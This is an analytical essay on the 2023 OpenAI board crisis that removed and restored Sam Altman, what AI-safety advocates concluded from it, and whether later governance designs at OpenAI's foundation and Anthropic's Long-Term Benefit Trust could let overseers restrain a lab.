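Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday after the dismissal, Toner told the other directors about a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, which would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side made the first approach. On a call with the directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the idea lasted "extremely briefly". Sutskever was very unhappy about the proposal, but recalled that the other three directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

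The proposed merger with Anthropic had some basis in the Charter, which committed OpenAI to help a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI, although nobody seems to have thought Anthropic was. It was a poor move because the staff had not accepted one new leader, and the merger would have put them under people who had quit OpenAI three years earlier. It also lent support to the claim that the directors were acting for Anthropic's benefit. If they wanted an experienced AI executive, they should have sounded out candidates in confidence before dismissing Altman, when they could still have postponed the dismissal.

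### Sutskever signs the letter

By early Monday Sutskever had signed the letter calling on the board, including himself, to resign. He wrote publicly that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). At the trial he said he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). He did not withdraw what he had written about Altman, and in his deposition he confirmed that the memo's central accusation had been his view at the time.

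The directors kept their legal majority after Sutskever changed sides. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still outvote him or even remove him. But they had lost their only colleague who worked at OpenAI and whom its researchers admired. Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, about the switch and presented it as a sign that the board was close to resigning.

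The three remaining directors had little with which to defend their decision, because the memos were secret and Sutskever, who wrote them, had joined the other side. They might have limited the damage by asking him to explain his reasons to the staff under his own name on the first day. He did defend the dismissal at a staff meeting that Friday and denied that it was a hostile takeover, but he gave no evidence.

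### The settlement

The directors agreed on Tuesday to take Altman back, but D'Angelo stayed on the board, although Altman had insisted that every director who had supported his removal should go. Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats for the time being, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. OpenAI also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board.

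Altman had a strong say in the talks that chose the new directors, who would supervise him. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which included vetting the new board with Nadella's approval, according to California Insider. Altman said he returned at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people.

By then the outgoing directors had only a little bargaining power, because Altman needed their signatures to return quickly and lawfully. They used it to keep D'Angelo on the board and secure the review. They would have done well to ask also for a written commitment that the new board would publish the reviewers' findings in full, and they might have asked for a director with experience of AI safety. Taylor promised a board whose experience would range "from technology to safety to policy", but the three new directors who joined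 in March 2024 had run companies, a large foundation and legal departments.

### Dishonesty, misunderstandings or a coup?

Toner and McCauley said the directors acted because they could not rely on what Altman told them. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". McCauley testified to real doubts about whether the directors could trust him. Four people who had worked closely with Altman, including Sutskever and Murati, testified that he had lied to, misled or deceived them. When Musk's lawyer listed the four, Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice.

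Altman described the same events as misunderstandings. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he told the jury, ABC7 News reported. He also criticised how the directors had handled his removal, and this complaint has some merit, since they never raised their concerns with him before dismissing him. But misunderstanding explains some episodes better than others. A founder might easily forget to mention who owned a fund he did not profit from, but it is harder to see how he could misunderstand whether a safety panel had approved a feature.

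Some of Altman's allies believed effective altruists had carried out a coup on behalf of Anthropic or people who wanted AI to slow down. In questioning Sutskever, Eddy traced the connections that made this plausible, from Toner through Open Philanthropy to Holden Karnofsky, his wife Daniela Amodei, and Anthropic. Toner had also praised Anthropic in print the month before and, according to Sutskever, favoured the merger.

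The sequence of events counts against the theory that effective altruists plotted Altman's dismissal, and people outside the movement did most of the work. Sutskever made the first move, and he disliked Toner's article and opposed the merger. His memo faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's earlier demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever testified that Altman should have rejected them outright. Murati supplied the evidence, and she told Nadella on the Monday that she did not want to lose researchers to Demis Hassabis or Musk. D'Angelo was not known to be part of the effective altruist network. The merger idea came up only after the dismissal, when the directors were short of candidates to replace Altman.

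Musk also used the word "coup", but he accused Microsoft of helping to engineer the events and seize the board. This is unlikely because the dismissal surprised Nadella, although Microsoft did gain from the settlement.

Personal conflict deserves more weight as an explanation than it usually gets. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces an email that Scott sent to Nadella and other Microsoft executives on Sunday morning, saying that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". Altman had reduced Sutskever's role that October, and the memo's complaint about Pachocki concerned who would run research. So Sutskever had a personal grievance, as many whistleblowers do, which is a reason to check his claims but not to dismiss them. Most probably, a falling-out among executives brought the directors evidence that confirmed what they already suspected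 about how they had been treated.

Neither the testimony nor the outside review supports the claim in some early reports that the dismissal was linked to Q\*, an OpenAI project that could reportedly solve school-level mathematics problems and had alarmed some of the company's researchers.

### The outside review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including Sutskever, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced the result in March 2024 and published a summary a few paragraphs long.

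According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the directors' public statement of 17 November had accurately described their decision and reasons, and that they had acted within their "broad discretion". It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible because a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not oblige it to. The lawyers therefore left open whether the directors had chosen well. Altman's supporters took the finding that removal was not mandated as vindication, and the new board expressed full confidence in him and Brockman and returned Altman to the board.

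WilmerHale was more critical of how the directors had acted. It found that they had fired Altman on "an abridged timeframe", without a full inquiry, warning to key stakeholders or a chance for him to respond. They had believed the dismissal would ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever came to a similar view, calling the process "rushed" and blaming the directors' inexperience "in board matters".

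OpenAI did not release a written report on the investigation, though many employees and executives had expected one, according to The New Yorker. Altman recalled that directors who joined later had received oral briefings, but a person involved disputed this. Taylor told reporters that the problem was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman", according to OODA Loop (2024). He did not say who caused the breakdown. Outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers believed that Altman had misled the directors, which would have justified their distrust, or that the directors had badly misjudged him. Shivon Zilis, a former director who is close to Musk, testified that the failure to tell the public what had happened worried her more than anything else in the affair.

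Taylor and Summers chose the reviewers, received their findings and decided what to publish. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. But the two directors had joined the board under an agreement to bring Altman back, and a damning report would have reopened the crisis they had come to end. The review would have been more convincing if the lawyers had published their own summary, even with names and private details removed.

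### Was it a fair test of inside influence?

People worried about AI wanted board seats so that somebody could stop a lab from doing something dangerous. In some respects, the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023 did not fit that purpose, because the directors were not trying to stop a launch or a training run. WilmerHale found that their decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and Shear wrote publicly that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. A co-founder had started the effort, and Toner was the only one of the four directors behind it who had come to the board through Open Philanthropy's circle. McCauley also had connections to effective altruism, but her stated complaints were about honesty and oversight.

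Candour and safety were more closely linked than those findings suggest, however, because several of the directors' examples concerned safety reviews that Altman had allegedly misreported. A director who depends on the chief executive for information cannot judge whether a model is dangerous if she cannot believe him. On that view, waiting for a dangerous model would have been a mistake, because the board would have relied on Altman to describe it.

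The vote shows how much influence Open Philanthropy gained from its earlier access. If Toner's seat had been empty, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have outvoted Altman and Brockman three to two. If a friend of Altman's had held it, the board would have split three to three and he would have kept his job. Her presence was therefore decisive only if the alternative was a director who would have backed Altman, and he might well have preferred such a person for the seat. People in the foundation's circle helped make the dismissal possible, but they did not initiate it and could not keep Altman out.

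The weakness of the board's formal power is also hard to separate from the directors' mistakes in using it. They misjudged the staff, barely explained their decision and relied on a successor who did not support them. Without these mistakes, the board might have kept more of the staff on its side, and Microsoft might then have had less reason to intervene. But some of the mistakes came from the directors' position. They could not consult managers without risking that Altman would find out, and telling Microsoft in advance would have warned his most powerful ally. The independent directors had jobs elsewhere, and Toner lived in Washington for at least part of the time, so they had few relationships with the staff to draw on.

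If the dispute had been about a dangerous system, the directors might have done better, since they would have had a reason they could state in one sentence and some of the researchers might have agreed with them. They might also have done worse, because the engineers who had built the system would probably have disputed the danger, the share sale would have been just as valuable, and Microsoft would have had an even stronger motive to hire the team. The episode is therefore good evidence about what happens when a board without money, computers or the staff's support dismisses a popular chief executive, but much weaker evidence about whether a director can change a decision by asking questions before anyone is ready to fight over it.

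The directors got a review and a larger board, and they kept Altman off that board for less than four months. Murati testified that after his return he was still slow to settle controversial questions and still told people what they wanted to hear.

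## What lessons did people in AI safety draw from the board crisis?

People who worried about AI agreed that OpenAI's board had failed, but some blamed the idea that a company can govern itself, others the four directors, and others the people who had helped OpenAI in the first place. The crisis changed behaviour less than one might expect from these arguments. Career advisers were still recommending a range of jobs at OpenAI three months later. They cut back those recommendations in mid-2024, after the Superalignment team had collapsed and journalists had obtained the company's exit contracts.

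### Leaving it to governments

A week after Sam Altman's return, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023), in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, concluded that a society that wants AI to arrive more slowly will need "top-down government regulation". Six months later, two of the directors who had dismissed him reached a similar conclusion in The Economist. Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, wrote that they had joined OpenAI hoping its structure could be a blueprint for others. They now believed that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and they wanted governments to start building regulation immediately.

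People in AI safety concluded that if OpenAI could not govern itself, a company with ordinary shareholders has little chance. OpenAI seemed the best case because it began as a charity with a public purpose, and the charity kept control when investors arrived. But its board was weak in practice. The directors had no staff of their own and learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, and OpenAI depended on one supplier for computers. A company could improve on all of that without any new law.

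Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board in the settlement, disputed Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley's account of the facts. They wrote in The Economist that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact, and that ChatGPT had run on a model already available for more than eight months. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley had complained that OpenAI never shared its outside lawyers' report or explained how they reached their conclusions. This dispute has little bearing on Toner and McCauley's claim about profit, because even an honest chief executive would face the same pressure from investors.

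Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, also distrusted OpenAI, calling it manipulative and reckless, but doubted that outside regulation would be enough, because what matters for preventing a catastrophe is too hard to specify.

Governments have had a mixed record since then. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it the next month. In 2026 the Trump administration had Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models suspended for several weeks under export controls and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials did this with few rules and little transparency. They held up launches, which OpenAI's directors never managed to do. But this was not the regulatory framework Toner and McCauley had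 asked for, and outsiders can't check an official's unexplained decision any better than a private board's.

### Blaming the directors

Some people thought OpenAI's nonprofit governance could have worked with a better board. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, published during the crisis, said the board had "botched its role badly". But somebody has to weigh a product's commercial value against its effects on everyone else, and the newsletter urged readers to ask why the board had acted before blaming nonprofit governance.

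The outside lawyers and Ilya Sutskever both later agreed that the directors had rushed. A defender of Open Philanthropy's grant pointed out that prediction markets had for a time put substantial odds on Altman staying out, which suggests that the outcome was not settled in advance. Traders knew little about what was happening inside the company, though, so their prices are weak evidence.

The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation supports this reading. People on a call after the firing told the magazine that the directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception, and that he answered, "I can't change my personality." Mowshowitz, who reproduces the passage, says Altman does not recall the remark but does not deny it. The directors never told the staff about the exchange. Altman meanwhile set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house and, by his own account of his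 phone records, spent over half of each day on calls.

Garrison Lovely, a journalist, accepted that the directors had botched the firing. But he argued in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* that OpenAI's structure was not robust to "a charismatic founder backed by a nearly $3 trillion company". This is a good answer to those who blame only the directors, because a safeguard is poor if it needs part-time directors to dismiss a famous founder almost perfectly at the first attempt. Demis Hassabis had come to a similar view of formal boards in a different way, and preferred to rely on personal influence.

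### The seats that lapsed

Others thought the decisive mistake came before 2023. In an online debate among effective altruists, one participant argued that 30 million dollars had not been a bad price for a vote at the future leader of the field, but that the deal lost its value when the seats were lost. At the start of 2023 about half the board seemed sympathetic to AI safety, and a year later none of it did. The participant was surprised that nobody had made keeping those seats a priority.

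Open Philanthropy could have asked for a lasting right to appoint a director in 2017, when OpenAI wanted its support. But Holden Karnofsky's seat went to Toner, who shared the foundation's concerns, and the seats that became vacant in 2023 had belonged to other directors. The four directors who fired Sam Altman in November already had enough votes. Another sympathetic director might have given them better advice, but could not have given them the staff's loyalty or Microsoft's computing power.

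The New Yorker also gave the most specific account so far of Karnofsky's vote on OpenAI's change to a capped-profit company. He objected that the deal badly undervalued the nonprofit and said, "I can't do that in good faith." Notes from the time record him voting against it. A lawyer for the board then warned that his dissent might be "a flag to investigate further", and the minutes list him as abstaining, apparently without his consent. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

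If the notes are right, the funder's board seat let Karnofsky object to the deal but not stop it. The lawyer's warning suggests that a recorded objection could have led a regulator to examine the conversion at the outset, so a director who expects to lose a vote can at least insist on accurate minutes.

Altman had also made an arrangement outside the board, privately promising Greg Brockman and Sutskever that he would step down as chief executive if they both asked him to. All three confirmed that the pact existed, though Brockman called it informal and Altman disputed how the magazine described it. The board was alarmed when it found out. The pact was no use in November 2023 because Brockman sided with Altman.

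### Shares against promises

Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, said that November that the crisis "highlights the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" (EA stands for effective altruism) and concluded that the world should not rely on them. Lovely pointed to one cause of this fragility, the employees' share sale that the firing had derailed.

The general argument is that equity gives a lab's staff and investors a reason to resist any safety decision that lowers the company's value. The lab cannot work without those people, so they can defeat a board that has the legal right to overrule them. This explains why a letter from employees could make the board back down, which no investor's vote could have done.

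One effective altruist objected that hardly anyone in AI safety had claimed governance schemes like OpenAI's would be enough. But Toner and McCauley had been cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's scheme, and the company had advertised it as a safeguard. Anthropic is a better counterexample, because its staff also hold equity and in 2026 it still refused the Pentagon's terms and held back its Mythos model. Anthropic's leaders wanted to make those decisions, though, so nobody had to impose them. Both cases fit a narrower rule, that a board will struggle to impose a costly decision on a chief executive whom shareholding staff support.

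### Regretting the help

Raemon drew a harsher lesson, hypothesizing that OpenAI had "co-opted EA into being a lukewarm ally it could exploit". On this view, the safety network should have treated the company as an ordinary profit-seeking business and should now pressure it instead of sending it recruits.

Another critic applied the same thinking to the 2017 grant. The critic argued that it had achieved little oversight, since the board could not remove Altman, and that it had helped OpenAI look safe and encouraged people to work there. The money could have funded an organisation the size of MIRI for about ten years at its 2017 budget, or about four at its 2020 budget. The critic wanted independent people to re-examine every major decision that Karnofsky and Paul Christiano had influenced.

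Defenders answered that the foundation had justified the grant as a way to partner with OpenAI, not to speed it up. One of them asked whether the critic would have called the effect on governance "underwhelming" if the firing had not been reversed. That is a fair objection to judging a gamble by its result, but Ben Hoffman had made much of the critic's case in 2017, before anyone knew the result.

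Another defender warned against scapegoating. Engineers at Google write "blameless" reviews of failures because people who fear punishment hide what they know, and an inquiry into the grant would need the cooperation of the people who made it. The reply was that managers at a company can demand answers from their staff, while nobody outside Open Philanthropy can demand them from its staff.

The money is probably the smaller part of the regret. One participant said that years of work by people who joined OpenAI to make its models more capable must be worth far more than 30 million dollars. The claim is plausible, but it can't be quantified because nobody knows how many of them would have stayed away without the network's approval.

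### Who chose these four people?

Critics of effective altruism asked why so few people had so much power. In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, Hélène Landemore and John Tasioulas were alarmed that OpenAI, "and incidentally the rest of us", were at the mercy of four directors who had barely explained themselves. They wanted corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity, and distrusted both appointed boards and slow state regulators.

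Semafor's journalists complained more crudely that the movement's followers seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". Lovely replied that only two of the four directors, Toner and Tasha McCauley, had deep ties to the movement. Long-time members he asked did not consider Adam D'Angelo a member, and D'Angelo's name had never appeared on the movement's main forum, where Toner's appeared 87 times. D'Angelo and Sutskever had each co-founded a company worth billions, so inexperience with business cannot be the whole explanation.

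Lovely thought effective altruists relied too much on heroic individuals and too little on institutions. He compared the crisis with the case of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and major donor to the movement. Early employees tried to force Bankman-Fried out of his trading firm in April 2018 over dishonesty and reckless risks, and resigned when they failed. They warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, but Bankman-Fried remained on its board until 2019. The people at OpenAI who had lost confidence in the chief executive had formal power, but they also failed to remove him permanently.

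Landemore and Tasioulas's objection applies at least as strongly to what came after. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, a response to the New Yorker's article, the cognitive scientist and AI industry critic Gary Marcus asked whether readers would want Altman alone to decide whether to release a model that could enable a massive biological or cyber attack. Without the four unelected directors, that decision would rest with one unelected executive.

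### What changed, and what people only asked for

Some shifts that people credit to the crisis had begun before it. President Biden signed an executive order on AI 18 days before the firing. The Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 in 2022, and Tallinn had declared that "Plan A failed" months before the board acted.

| Change | Date | Done or requested? | Under way before the crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|
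| Outside groups test models before release | From 2022 | Done | Yes |
| OpenAI releases most former staff from promises not to criticise it | May 2024 | Done | No |
| 80,000 Hours lists only security and direct safety jobs at OpenAI | By July 2024 | Done | Its advice was already cautious |
| Labs let staff warn the public about risks | June 2024 | Requested | No |
| 80,000 Hours ranks policy careers above technical safety research | August 2024 | Done | Interest in policy was already growing |
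| The US government helps build tools for slowing AI | July 2026 | Requested | Calls for a pause were |

There is less public evidence of change among funders. By August 2024 Open Philanthropy had published profiles of the people it hoped to see working on AI governance, but these don't show what it funded.

### The exit contracts and the right to warn

OpenAI's exit contracts included a lifelong ban on criticism. They predated the crisis but became public only in May 2024. Vox reported, in a passage quoted by Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. Because the contracts put shares at risk, equity gave staff a reason to defend OpenAI in November and, after they left, a reason to keep quiet.

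Altman apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he "did not know this was happening". Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox a few days later suggest that he did know, since he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the terms. On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares whether or not they had signed. It released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

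The contracts also embarrassed the people who had relied on access. When somebody raised the subject with Karnofsky in 2022, he replied that he had not signed such an agreement himself and did not know whether OpenAI used them. Critics said he could have asked Toner, who was then on the board. As a director, she could have requested the contracts, and doing so would have had far milder consequences for her than a fight over the chief executive.

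On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the companies' financial reasons to avoid oversight. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help much, because those laws concern illegal acts and many dangerous things a lab might do are legal.

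They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies should not use contracts, or threats to vested shares, to stop people criticising them over risks.
2. They should give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. They should let staff discuss risks in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. They should not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

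Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees signed anonymously, as did two former ones, which suggests that the release from the contracts two weeks earlier had not ended the fear of speaking openly. The signatories did not describe a specific dangerous system, so readers could not judge how urgent their worries were. The fourth principle was the hardest for a company to accept because it lets an employee decide when the other channels have failed. OpenAI had a similar disagreement, over the handling of sensitive information, with three safety researchers it fired in 2026.

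The crisis was only part of what motivated the signatories. According to Fortune, Daniel Kokotajlo said his concerns about OpenAI's culture began before November 2023, and that the removal of three directors focused on AGI safety largely settled the matter.

### Advice about working at the labs

The best-dated record of a change of mind comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. An older version of its guide *Should you work at a leading AI company?* listed the "possibility of shaping the lab's approach to governance, security, and standards" among the advantages of working at one. In February 2024, three months after the crisis, the charity's Benjamin Hilton still defended listing lab jobs, including some outside safety.

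80,000 Hours decided in May to revise its guide to working at frontier AI companies because events of the previous year had made it more concerned about such work (80,000 Hours and Koehler, 2024). The new version, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, advises that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join, though it is a bonus for people who would do useful work there anyway. The charity still saw reasons to take these jobs, but inside influence was in effect no longer a main one.

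The guide cites the board crisis as a reason to doubt that OpenAI would reliably put safety first, particularly because Altman had seemed willing to take the staff to Microsoft, where the nonprofit's mission would not bind them. It also tells readers to stay financially ready to quit and to keep friends whose incomes do not depend on the company, which are sensible precautions against what happened to OpenAI's staff that November.

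Raemon wanted the charity to remove OpenAI from its job board. Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied that it had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. He argued that even a reckless company does not want its models stolen, and that the world is safer if thieves fail. Raemon answered that OpenAI's job labels meant little, and estimated a 60 per cent chance that one advertised alignment job was mainly about making models more capable. Barnes said he would stop listing a team's jobs if it published no relevant safety research in about a year. This test is useful, but it would detect a misleading job title only after people had taken the job.

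In August 2024 the charity also moved AI governance and policy above technical safety research in its career rankings. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) gives many reasons, including a growing number of jobs, governments' greater readiness to act and the industry's resistance to regulation, but the board crisis is not one of them. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that the crisis pushed people into policy work, though the same events may have affected both.

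The guide points readers towards government institutes and outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, but it doesn't rule out working at labs that seem more responsible. It cites a scorecard, AI Lab Watch, on which Anthropic scored highest, and Jan Leike moved there within weeks of leaving OpenAI. Many people had therefore lost confidence in OpenAI without giving up on working inside labs. The charity discloses that its largest funder was co-founded by Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This is relevant to readers choosing between the two companies, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

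### Second thoughts in 2026

Until 2026, outsiders judging the directors had only partial evidence. Two watchdog groups had collected legal documents, press reports and insiders' accounts in "The OpenAI Files". Nolan (2025) described the collection as a call for ethical leadership and public accountability. The New Yorker's article and Musk's lawsuit then added private notes and sworn testimony.

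Mowshowitz thought the magazine's account was mostly fair and fit what he had already reported, though it was framed to make things look suspicious. The account hardened his view of the outside review, which he called "mostly fake". Some OpenAI directors told the magazine that continuing doubts could create "a need for another investigation". The new evidence supported the view that the directors who fired Altman had good reason to act. It gave less support to the view that a better-managed firing would have lasted, since it also showed how quickly and thoroughly Altman had organised his return.

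Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) argued more broadly that the trial and the labs' deals with the Pentagon showed the founders' talk of safety and the public good giving way to competition for market share. That fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which had lost its standing with the Pentagon by refusing to drop its limits.

Lab employees who signed the July 2026 statement on slowing AI mostly wanted the option to slow down later, not an immediate pause. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted support from a third party when the time came. A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less careful rivals, so the signatories wanted an outside body that could hold every lab to the same rules. Toner and McCauley had asked for something similar, but the signatories still worked at the labs.

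Not everyone in AI safety gave up on board seats. Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026. Two years earlier, Raemon had written that new directors might change his mind somewhat if they said plainly how OpenAI had broken its commitments and acted to hold Altman accountable.

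## Would a different form of internal control hold under pressure?

OpenAI's directors had the votes to remove the chief executive in November 2023, but they lost because the staff could leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Two later designs try to protect a lab's mission by other means. OpenAI rebuilt its structure in October 2025 under conditions from two state attorneys general, and Anthropic described its own in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Both would probably help cautious managers resist investors, but neither would reliably let overseers remove a chief executive whom the staff support. At Anthropic, the founders and employees could apparently overrule the overseers by voting, without anyone threatening to resign.

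### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the charity would give up control of its commercial arm but keep shares in it. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could both have challenged the plan in court. In May 2025, after talks with their offices, OpenAI said that the charity would keep control. This is the clearest case since Altman's return of overseers changing a lab's plans, and these overseers were elected officials with no stake in the company.

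The new structure took effect that October. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the capped-profit company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The new company has no cap on those returns. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reports that the foundation appoints every director of the company and that its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. But the foundation owns only 26 per cent of the company, according to a summary of *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*, a paper by two Harvard legal scholars.

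Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published the main conditions when the restructuring closed:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' returns.
- The committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings.
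- Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors, including that chair, who did not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

These conditions address the 2023 board's poor information and its lack of any good option short of dismissing the chief executive. They do less to ensure independence. Gioino reports that nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board, so the foundation is mostly supervising itself. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board only a month before the deadline for separate directors.

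Jesse Fried, one of the two Harvard scholars, told Gioino that the foundation's directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He worries that investors could lose a great deal if the directors again acted on their own view of the mission. People in AI safety tend to worry that the directors will never act. Both worries can be right, because nobody outside can easily make the directors act or stop them.

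Fried does not expect the present directors to "do anything crazy". Altman had a strong say in choosing all of them except Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, so Gioino's claim that Altman himself selected the directors is too simple. Critics have noticed that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. Fried thinks this matters little while the attorneys general still require the foundation to look after safety. He is more concerned that OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement if it made the company's shares hard to sell.

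OpenAI tells its critics that the charity remains in control and now has a large stake that can pay for its work. The charity does have control on paper, as it did in 2023.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave people outside the company the power to choose most of its directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats, acts through a special class of stock that pays nothing but carries the right to elect and remove directors. The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and elect their own successors to one-year terms. Anthropic describes them as a "check" on how it develops and deploys AI (Anthropic (2026)).

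*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a design in which the trustees would first choose one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. The board now has seven seats, and the Trust fills four of them. The outsiders on DeepMind's proposed 3-3-3 board would have had a weaker position, since they could not have won a vote alone.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed in October 2026, adds a second centre of power. Before the shares go on sale, Anthropic will issue one special share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. This share will carry 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The public can buy only Class A shares, which together carry at most 49.9 per cent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*,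 explains that issuing more stock cannot dilute the founders' share, and that the founders keep its votes even if they give away nearly all their other shares. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent.

A majority of the founders must agree on how to use the special share. If they deadlock, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. For example, if Class A holders vote 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal, the founders' 50.1 per cent also divides 60 to 40, and the public's choice wins. Ordinary shareholders can therefore decide a matter only when the founders are deadlocked.

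The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days, so five would have to leave. The Trust's stock has no expiry date. If the founders' share lapsed, the trustees would still choose most of the board, and public shareholders would elect the rest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they stay and that the Trust will run it afterwards. On his reading, the Trust is mainly a succession plan and does little to restrain the people in charge now.

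Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust still looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support this view. In October 2026 they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Investors and journalists would take them seriously, but none made a career of studying how advanced AI might go wrong.

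### Who can abolish the overseers?

Before the filing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the Trust and remove the directors it had chosen. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call this a "kill switch". Fried likes it because trustees who know that investors can remove them will push the company a little in the direction they prefer and back off before a fight. It is a defect for people who wanted a body that could refuse investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post, had warned that the Trust Agreement could leave the trustees with little practical power even if nobody who wrote it intended that.

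Mowshowitz writes that, under the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Non-founder employees will receive a class of stock that pays nothing and votes only on limited matters. Anthropic is in effect giving a vote to the kind of coalition that defeated OpenAI's board.

Staff at a safety-minded lab may be better judges of the mission than outside investors, and a staff vote is a more orderly way to settle a dispute than a weekend of resignation threats. But employees also own ordinary shares, so they have the same financial reason to resist a costly safety decision that OpenAI's staff had.

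The table puts the same questions to all three arrangements.

| Question | OpenAI's board, 2023 | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic, under its 2026 filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the overseers? | The directors themselves | Foundation directors choose their successors and the company's board | Trustees choose their successors and four of seven directors |
| Who can change the rules? | The directors | OpenAI, but it needs the attorneys general to drop their conditions | Founders and employees together can overrule the Trust |
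| What information are they owed? | Records, if they ask | The safety committee's chair can attend company board meetings | Trustees get advance notice of some major actions |
| Who outside can enforce the duty? | State attorneys general | State attorneys general, with written conditions | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| What can others do by leaving? | Staff can join Microsoft, which also supplies the computers | Staff can still leave together, but OpenAI has more suppliers | Staff can leave or vote, and some funding depends on revenue |

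### Running November 2023 again at OpenAI

Nobody has tested either design in a dispute over a chief executive, so what follows is inference.

A senior manager might tell the foundation's directors that Altman has misreported a safety review, as Mira Murati said he did with GPT-4 Turbo. In 2023 the directors could do little with such a complaint except use it to build a case for dismissing him. Now the safety committee could hold back the model until it had seen the review. Staff might be furious about a missed launch date, but few would resign over it, and Microsoft would have no reason to offer everyone a job. The new design is most likely to hold in a case like this. The committee would still depend on managers for the test results, so it could miss a problem that nobody reported.

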